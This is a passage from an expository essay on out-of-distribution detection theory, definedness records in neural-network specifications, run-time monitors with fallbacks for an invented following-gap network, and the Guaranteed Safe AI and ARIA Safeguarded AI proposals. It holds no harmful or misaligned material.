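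The theorem applies to every monitor that classifies a single input by its contents, including range checks, boxes and DeepInfer. Monitoring a late layer can't remove the overlap, because identical inputs produce identical activations. But the theorem doesn't affect Cheng and colleagues' guarantee. Their verifier proves a claim about every list of activations in S, whatever image it came from. If an unfamiliar image passes the monitor and h outputs 1, the network still doesn't steer far left. The weak point is h, which may output 0 on an unfamiliar right-hand bend.

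Measuring performance by AUC, which doesn't depend on α, doesn't solve the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for AUC. A detector should rank the outside speeds as the most suspicious, but the training data don't show whether those speeds lie between 10 and 15 or between 25 and 30.

### Detectors that are too simple

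Errors can be unavoidable even when the two distributions do not overlap. Suppose half the training speeds lie between 10 and 12 and the other half between 28 and 30, while outside speeds lie between 18 and 22. If each available detector accepts only a single interval, any detector that accepts both training groups also accepts every outside speed. The detector must therefore either miss every outside speed or raise a false alarm on half the training speeds, and the better choice again depends on α.

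Fang and colleagues prove a general version using the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of detectors is. It is the largest number of points that the detectors can divide into "accept" and "reject" in every possible way. For single intervals it is 2, because no interval accepts the outer two of three points and rejects the middle one. They show that detection is not learnable over all pairs of separate distributions if the VC dimension is finite, every input is rejected by at least one detector, and at least one detector accepts infinitely many inputs.

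A monitor with a fixed number of boxes on a fixed network normally has a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to it. This theorem does not cover a monitor that can add boxes without limit as data arrive. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection of separate distributions is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Digital images meet this condition, but that helps very little. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness. An algorithm could accept only the images it has been given, but it would raise false alarms on almost every new image until it had been given most of the images the camera will ever take.

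### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the available detectors and found that separate distributions were still not enough for learnability. They also relaxed the definition of learnability to allow a non-uniform learner, which determines during collection when to stop gathering examples, so the number can depend on the training distribution instead of being fixed in advance as it is for a uniform learner.

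Two cases show why even the non-uniform learner fails:

- **Case A:** training speeds are spread evenly from 10 to 30 m/s, and the outside speed is 60.
- **Case B:** training speeds take only a billion evenly spaced values from 10 to 30, and outside speeds lie halfway between them.

In both cases, the outside speeds do not overlap with the training speeds. In case A, a successful learner must eventually stop and accept almost every speed from 10 to 30. In case B, the examples look the same up to that point, so the learner stops there too. For most positions of the billion values, its detector accepts most of the speeds between them, which it should reject.

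Case B is contrived, but a theorem about all separate distributions has to include it. Garov and Chaudhuri next asked which assumptions exclude such cases:

| Assumption, besides separate distributions | Detector that works | Is a number of examples fixed in advance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | no |
| Outside inputs are more than a known distance τ from familiar ones | accept anything within τ of an example | if familiar inputs lie within a known diameter |
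| The density of familiar or outside inputs changes gradually, at a known rate | accept a small region around each example, or regions where the estimated density is high | if familiar inputs lie within a known diameter |
| Familiar inputs form a convex region in two or more dimensions | none | no |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | accept the convex hull of the examples | no |

The second row describes many practical distance-based detectors. Its detector never misses an outside input if the assumption about τ is true. With τ = 2 m/s and training speeds from 10 to 30 m/s, the detector may accept 8 m/s. The assumption implies that 8 m/s isn't an outside speed, yet the following-gap network recommends too short a gap at that speed. An engineer who chooses τ therefore decides in advance which unfamiliar inputs don't matter.

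The number of examples can also grow very quickly with the number of inputs. Covering all lists of d numbers from 0 to 1 takes 5ᵈ boxes if each box reaches 0.1 in each direction from its center. That is 5 boxes for one number, 3,125 for five, and about 10⁵⁴⁸ for 784 pixels. Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, so they may need far fewer boxes, but nobody knows how many.

The convex hull of some points is the smallest convex region that contains them. When each example is a single number, the hull is the range from the lowest example to the highest, which is what a range monitor records. If the familiar speeds form one interval and all outside speeds lie beyond it, this monitor flags every outside speed, and a fixed number of examples is enough to make false alarms rare.

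With two neurons, a box is larger than the convex hull. Suppose the familiar activations fill a disc. The tightest box around it is a square, and 21% of the square lies outside the disc, in the corners. A box monitor accepts unfamiliar activations in those corners no matter how much data it records. The difference limits that Cheng and colleagues added cut off some of the corners. The convex hull excludes them all, but it can raise many false alarms if most of the familiar activations lie near the edge of the disc, because the hull of a few points on the edge leaves out most of the edge.

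Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to satisfy assumptions like these. This seems plausible, but an engineer can't confirm any assumption about inputs outside the training distribution by collecting more inputs from inside it.

### Learning functions that have gaps

In *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (2021), Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran study the learning of partial concepts, which give each input the label 0, 1 or no label. The theory assumes that all inputs, in training and afterwards, come from one distribution that produces only inputs that the concept labels.

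"The road bends strongly to the right" is naturally a partial concept, because people can label a sharp bend 1 and a straight road 0, but a slight bend has no clear label. Leaving unclear cases undefined can make learning much easier. For example, classifiers that separate two groups of 784-pixel images by a flat boundary through the origin have VC dimension 784. If we scale every image to length at most 1 and leave the label undefined within 0.1 of the boundary, the VC dimension is at most 100, however many pixels we add.

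Alon and colleagues prove that a class of partial concepts is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, counting only points where the concepts are defined. They also prove that some classes are very easy to learn but can't be totalised without making the VC dimension infinite, however we fill the gaps with 0s and 1s. Lean's filler value for 1/0 causes little trouble because it concerns one function, whereas here the filler values have to work for a whole class of functions at once.

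The theorem helps explain how h could learn to recognise clear bends from clear examples. It doesn't limit any of the monitors, because it assumes that inputs in the gap never occur. The learned program still returns 0 or 1 for a slight bend, and the theorem provides no way to detect that the input is in the gap.

### Testing for a shift before answering

A learner can avoid some of these obstacles if it sees the new inputs before it answers. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024), Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan give the learner labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the distribution it will face. The learner either refuses to answer or accepts and outputs a classifier, which must, with high probability, have a low error rate on the new distribution. The learner must also accept, with high probability, when the two input distributions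 are the same, which rules out a learner that always refuses.

Suppose the correct answer is "long" above some unknown speed and "short" below it. In the training data, the highest speed labelled "short" is 19.9 m/s and the lowest labelled "long" is 20.1 m/s. Every boundary that fits the data lies between these two speeds, so all such boundaries give the same answers outside that range. The learner then receives 1,000 unlabelled speeds from a new road. If only three lie between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s, any boundary that fits the data misclassifies at most three, and the learner can accept. If 400 lie there, it should refuse.

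The learner can accept even if half the new speeds are above 30 m/s, although a range monitor would warn at each of those speeds. But this assumes that a single boundary gives the correct answer on both roads. A less restricted class could include both the following-gap network N and its rival M, which agree at every speed up to 30 m/s and disagree above it. A learner that considers both possible must refuse when many of the new speeds are above 30 m/s.

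When speed is the only input, it is easy to find where the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. Klivans and colleagues give efficient methods for some harder cases, such as flat boundaries in many dimensions and decision trees. These methods work when the training inputs follow particular distributions, such as a Gaussian, and the new inputs can follow any distribution. None of these results covers a large network that reads camera images.

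Their test also evaluates a collection of inputs as a whole, so it can't replace a monitor that checks each image. If one image in 1,000 falls where the classifiers that fit the training data disagree, the learner can accept the whole collection with an error rate of at most about 0.1%, and the car receives no warning when that image arrives.

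## Whether a specification should record that the model is defined

A range monitor for the following-gap network N and the proof that N's gaps are long enough both need the numbers 10 and 30. Engineers can record those numbers in several places or not record them at all. Their choice determines who has to look at the numbers and whether anything happens when the car leaves the range.

### Four ways to write the record

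Let D(v) mean 10 ≤ v ≤ 30. Let A be a version of N that returns N(v) when D(v) is true and the extra value "no answer" when it is false. The one-second requirement can then take four forms:

| Form of record | The requirement |
|---|---|
| Unwritten assumption | for all v, N(v) ≥ v |
| Condition in each property | for all v, if 10 ≤ v ≤ 30, then N(v) ≥ v |
| Definedness predicate, stated once for N | for all v, if D(v), then N(v) ≥ v |
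| "No answer" output | for all v, A(v) is "no answer" or A(v) ≥ v |

The first form is false as written, and a verifier will return a counterexample such as 60 or 8 m/s. The engineer then has to remember which counterexamples to ignore. Both speeds lie outside the unwritten range, so an engineer who dismisses 60 for that reason should also dismiss 8, although 8 m/s is an ordinary speed in town.

VNN-LIB 2.0 uses the second form. Roy and colleagues designed its network declarations as interfaces, which give the number type and shape of each input but not its range. Engineers can therefore re-export a model without rewriting their queries. But they have to repeat the range in each query, and every repetition is another chance to mistype it.

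With the third form, a checker can require a proof of D(t) wherever N(t) appears, as PVS does for types. Vehicle's validInput is only a partial version of this, because authors don't have to use it. The second form still has one advantage, since it allows different properties to have different ranges. N(v) ≥ v holds up to 40 m/s, but "the gap never shrinks as the speed rises" holds only up to 30. Requiring every property to use D would lose the proof of N(v) ≥ v for speeds from 30 to 40, so the checker should let authors explicitly specify a wider range for a property.

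The fourth form changes the program as well as its description. At 60 m/s the car now receives a value that the rest of the software has to handle, instead of 20 metres.

### Translating between the forms

Mathematically, four kinds of function can carry the same record, and each converts into the next:

1. Start with the total function N paired with D. Removing N's values outside D gives the partial function K.
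2. To get a function on a restricted type, declare a type that contains exactly the inputs where K has a value.
3. To get A, return the function's value for inputs of that type and "no answer" for all others.
4. To get back to a pair, let D(v) mean that A(v) is not "no answer", and replace "no answer" with a filler value.

The round trip preserves D but not N. If the filler value is 0, the engineer gets a function that returns 0 at 60 m/s, where N returned 20. Starting from M instead of N would have produced the same K. The pair is therefore the only one of the four that describes what the program does outside D, which anyone investigating an accident at 60 m/s would need to know.

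Step 3 is also difficult in practice, because A is a program only if some program can decide whether an input belongs to the type. For N, this takes two comparisons. If K stands for a program that may run forever, no general method can return "no answer" exactly when K would never finish, because that would solve the halting problem. If the type is "photographs of roads", nobody knows how to write the test. Software running in a car can't use a predicate that no program can evaluate, even though a specification can.

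If the engineer keeps N and discards D, the range from 10 to 30 is lost. N's formula has corners at 5 and 30, and one of them happens to coincide with the end of the training range, but a reader can't tell which one from the formula. At 10 m/s, where the training data begin, N is a straight line. Discarding the range from "N with 10 to 30", "N with 12 to 28" or "N with all speeds" leaves the same N, so no analysis of N can recover the right range.

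A verifier can still work out from N alone that every speed from 10 to 40 meets the requirement. Using that range as D would be a mistake, because the claim "N meets the requirement wherever D holds" would then be true by construction. The program and the standard for its operators still determine whether N is defined in the computed sense, meaning that it returns a value. The specified and supported senses depend on the task and the data, so they have to come from outside the network.

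### What a record is good for

A record of where the model is defined shows what callers have to prove. For example, a planning module might call N(v + 5) to calculate the gap the car will need in five seconds, when it will be travelling 5 m/s faster. A checker then requires D(v + 5), which holds when 5 ≤ v ≤ 25. That range becomes the module's own definedness condition, which its callers have to prove in turn. Without a record, the module at 38 m/s would call N(43) and return a gap of 37 metres, which is 6 metres too short. The record helps where callers can prove the condition or test for it, which they often can't do for a camera image.

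Recording D also lets the car's program test it and fall back to a gap of v metres when D is false. A condition inside a verifier's query has no effect on the road, because the car never runs the query.

A good switch needs a fallback that matches N at the ends of D, as well as a trigger. At 30 m/s N recommends 50 metres, but just above 30 the fallback recommends 30 metres. A driver cruising at about that speed would see the recommendation jump back and forth by 20 metres, although every value satisfies the one-second rule. People would only think to check for this jump if they knew where D ends. A better fallback returns v metres below 10 m/s, and the larger of v and 50 metres above 30 m/s. It meets the rule at every speed and matches N at both ends of D.

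The third benefit comes with retraining. If engineers add data from town driving and train a network for speeds from 1 to 40 m/s, they change the definition of D in one place and don't have to edit any of the properties. They must rerun the proofs about the network, but callers who had proved 10 ≤ v ≤ 30 can keep their proofs, because the new range includes the old one. If D shrinks to 12 to 28, those callers must prove the narrower range instead. VNN-LIB 2.0 helps with part of this, since a query can refer to two networks with the same structure but different weights. An engineer can check whether the old and new networks ever differ by more than 2 metres between 10 and 30 m/s, but must again write the range into the query.

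The unchanged text has a drawback too. If D shrinks to a single speed, the wording of "For all v, if D(v), then N(v) ≥ v" stays the same, and so does the verifier's report that it holds.

### Objections, and a coverage requirement

The data manifold usually has no precise definition, as Cordeiro and colleagues concede, so a predicate called "onManifold" would be a guess. Stating that guess as a precise formula may lead readers to believe that somebody knows where the network can be trusted.

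Leaving D out doesn't remove the guess, because the proof and the deployment still depend on it. It is better to record something the engineers know. The record should keep facts about the data, such as "the training speeds ran from 10 to 30 m/s", separate from conclusions, such as "N is reliable from 10 to 30 m/s". For a camera, the fact might be that a named detector, with a stated error rate on a stated set of images, accepted the input, which is rightly a weaker claim than "onManifold".

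The second objection is that a narrow D makes claims easy to prove. If D contains only the speed 20, a single calculation proves the requirement, and if D is empty, the claim is vacuously true. An engineer under pressure to deliver a proof can remove from D the inputs where the requirement fails.

The specification should therefore also state how much D has to cover. Suppose a log of 10,000 speed readings from a moving car contains 2,800 below 10 m/s, 6,500 from 10 to 30 m/s, 690 above 30 and up to 40 m/s, and 10 above 40 m/s. Of the readings from 10 to 30 m/s, 900 lie between 19 and 21 m/s. These numbers, like the network, are invented.

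| D | Share of readings covered | Does N(v) ≥ v hold throughout D? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 21 m/s | 9% | yes |
| 10 to 30 m/s | 65% | yes |
| 10 to 40 m/s | 71.9% | yes |
| above 0, up to 40 m/s | 99.9% | no (for example at 8 m/s) |

If the specification requires 95% coverage, N can't meet it with any choice of D. The requirement fails at every reading below 10 or above 40, so any D on which it holds covers at most 71.9%. The engineer has to either retrain the network for town driving or hand more than a quarter of the driving to the fallback and disclose this.

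The readings have to come from the road. Measured on the training data, the range from 10 to 30 covers 100%, and the problem in town disappears. A single percentage can also hide an important group. A D from 0 to 30 would cover 93% of the readings in this log while leaving out all the fastest motorway driving. An engineer can avoid percentages by naming the speeds that D must include:

for all v, if 0 < v ≤ 36, then D(v).

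The upper limit of 36 m/s is about 130 km/h. With D from 10 to 30, this fails at 8 m/s, and a verifier can find that counterexample without any log.

Wanting to cover more inputs creates the opposite temptation, to widen D beyond what the evidence supports. A proof that N(v) ≥ v prevents this, because it must hold on the whole of D. A claim about average accuracy can still go beyond the evidence unless the test data come from the whole of D.

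The third objection is about the work required. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides on aircraft, raises the question of whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They clearly can for N. But when the input comes from a camera, D may be another neural network, which can also receive inputs outside its training distribution.

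Sometimes the engineer doesn't need D. The slides list monitors for a component's inputs, its outputs, and the state of the whole system, such as an aircraft's position on the runway. For the following-gap network, the program can check whether N(s) ≥ s for the current speed reading s, and use the fallback if not. This catches the faults at 8 and 60 m/s with one comparison and no knowledge of the training data. It also accepts N's 45 metres at 35 m/s, which a range check would reject unnecessarily.

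I think this is the best argument against insisting on D everywhere, but it works only where the program can evaluate the requirement at run time. If a network steers from camera images and must not steer off the road, checking its output requires knowing where the road is, which may be what the network was meant to find out. An output check also covers only the requirements somebody wrote, so a recommended gap of 1,000 metres would pass.

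### One record or three

A single flag that combines the computed, specified and supported senses looks simpler than three. Consider the range test from the PVS example, with a fallback of s metres:

if 10 ≤ s ≤ 30, then return N(s); otherwise return s.

The result is at least s for every real number s, yet the program responds badly to two of these three readings:

| Reading s | What is missing | Result | Better response |
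|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | training data | 60 metres | 60 metres |
| −5 | a right answer | −5 metres | report a sensor fault |
| NaN | a usable number | NaN | report an error |

The reading of −5 is the worrying case. The proof covers it, since −5 ≥ −5, but the car may be travelling at 25 m/s with a broken sensor. The flag triggers the fallback both for speeds that lack training data, where the fallback is correct, and for readings that aren't speeds, where it is meaningless. Reversing the merger is no better, because if the engineer treats every non-negative speed as valid on the grounds that the task specifies an answer for it, the program runs N at 60 m/s and returns 20 metres.

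Separate records also let the engineer require that every specified speed up to 36 m/s be supported. If one predicate covers both senses, this coverage requirement becomes "if D(v), then D(v)", which is true of any network.

The specified inputs should be recorded with the task, because N, M and any later network share them, and the supported inputs with a particular trained network and its data, because they change with retraining. An engineer should prove whether the program returns a usable number, for example with a query that searches for NaN. If the proof shows that it does for all specified inputs, the engineer needs only to note the result.

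### When a model of the world stops applying

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining three components to obtain proofs about AI systems far more capable than a gap recommender. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so the question becomes where the world model applies rather than where the network is defined.

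Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model's domain of applicability to be represented explicitly, and the relevant parts to be open to audit or monitoring at run time. They note that designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time. They answer the objection that no model of the world can be accurate enough by saying that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who would leave the assumptions unwritten, though it doesn't show that anyone can write them well.

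They also show how to allow for error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a car's controller takes one step per second and ε is one in a million, the formula gives at least 99.6% for an hour of driving, but only 34% for 300 hours. If a monitor caught 99% of the model's failures in time, and the backup were safe every time, the figure for 300 hours would rise to about 98.9%. Most of the guarantee would then depend on the monitor, and the learnability results show that no monitor can be trained to catch every kind of departure. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting how long a system may run before somebody verifies it again, which would give the record an expiry date.

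In their example, a self-driving car has a full specification for the situations its designers modelled and a smaller core specification for everything else. Monitors check the assumptions about the operating domain and start a backup controller before the car leaves that domain, since just switching off the main controller would be dangerous in a moving car. The backup relies on weaker assumptions, so its D is wider, and there may be several such levels.

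For proofs based on physics, they add to the specification that the system must never leave the conditions where the theory is accurate. Staying within D then becomes part of what must be proved about the system's behaviour. A cruise control that uses N could likewise be required to keep the car at or below 30 m/s, though requiring it never to drive below 10 m/s would be impractical.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), calls for a backup policy that takes over when verification of the main one fails, and that gives up some performance for guarantees in a wider variety of situations. It also proposes monitoring the sensor readings and estimates used in the safety proof. This keeps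 the monitor small, but if a proof about gaps leaves out ice, nobody has a reason to monitor the road surface.

The programme changed direction in late 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated machine-learning team seemed less valuable. ARIA dropped that strand and extended its verification tools from controlling physical systems to software and hardware. A formally verified firewall was a leading candidate for a first demonstration.

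*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, keeps the run-time check of observations against the world model as an extra layer of defence. For automated control, it describes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together as one system. Certifying them together partly answers the worry about verifying D. In the gap recommender, nobody has to verify D separately, because a proof that the whole program returns at least v metres at every speed v will fail if D wrongly includes 8 m/s. But the proof still assumes that the sensor reports the true speed. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on such assumptions and on the specifications as AI does more of the proving, and wants tools that help people audit them.

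The record is easier to write for software, since a firewall's possible inputs are strings of bits and a proof can cover all of them. But the machine that runs the firewall still has to behave as the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.
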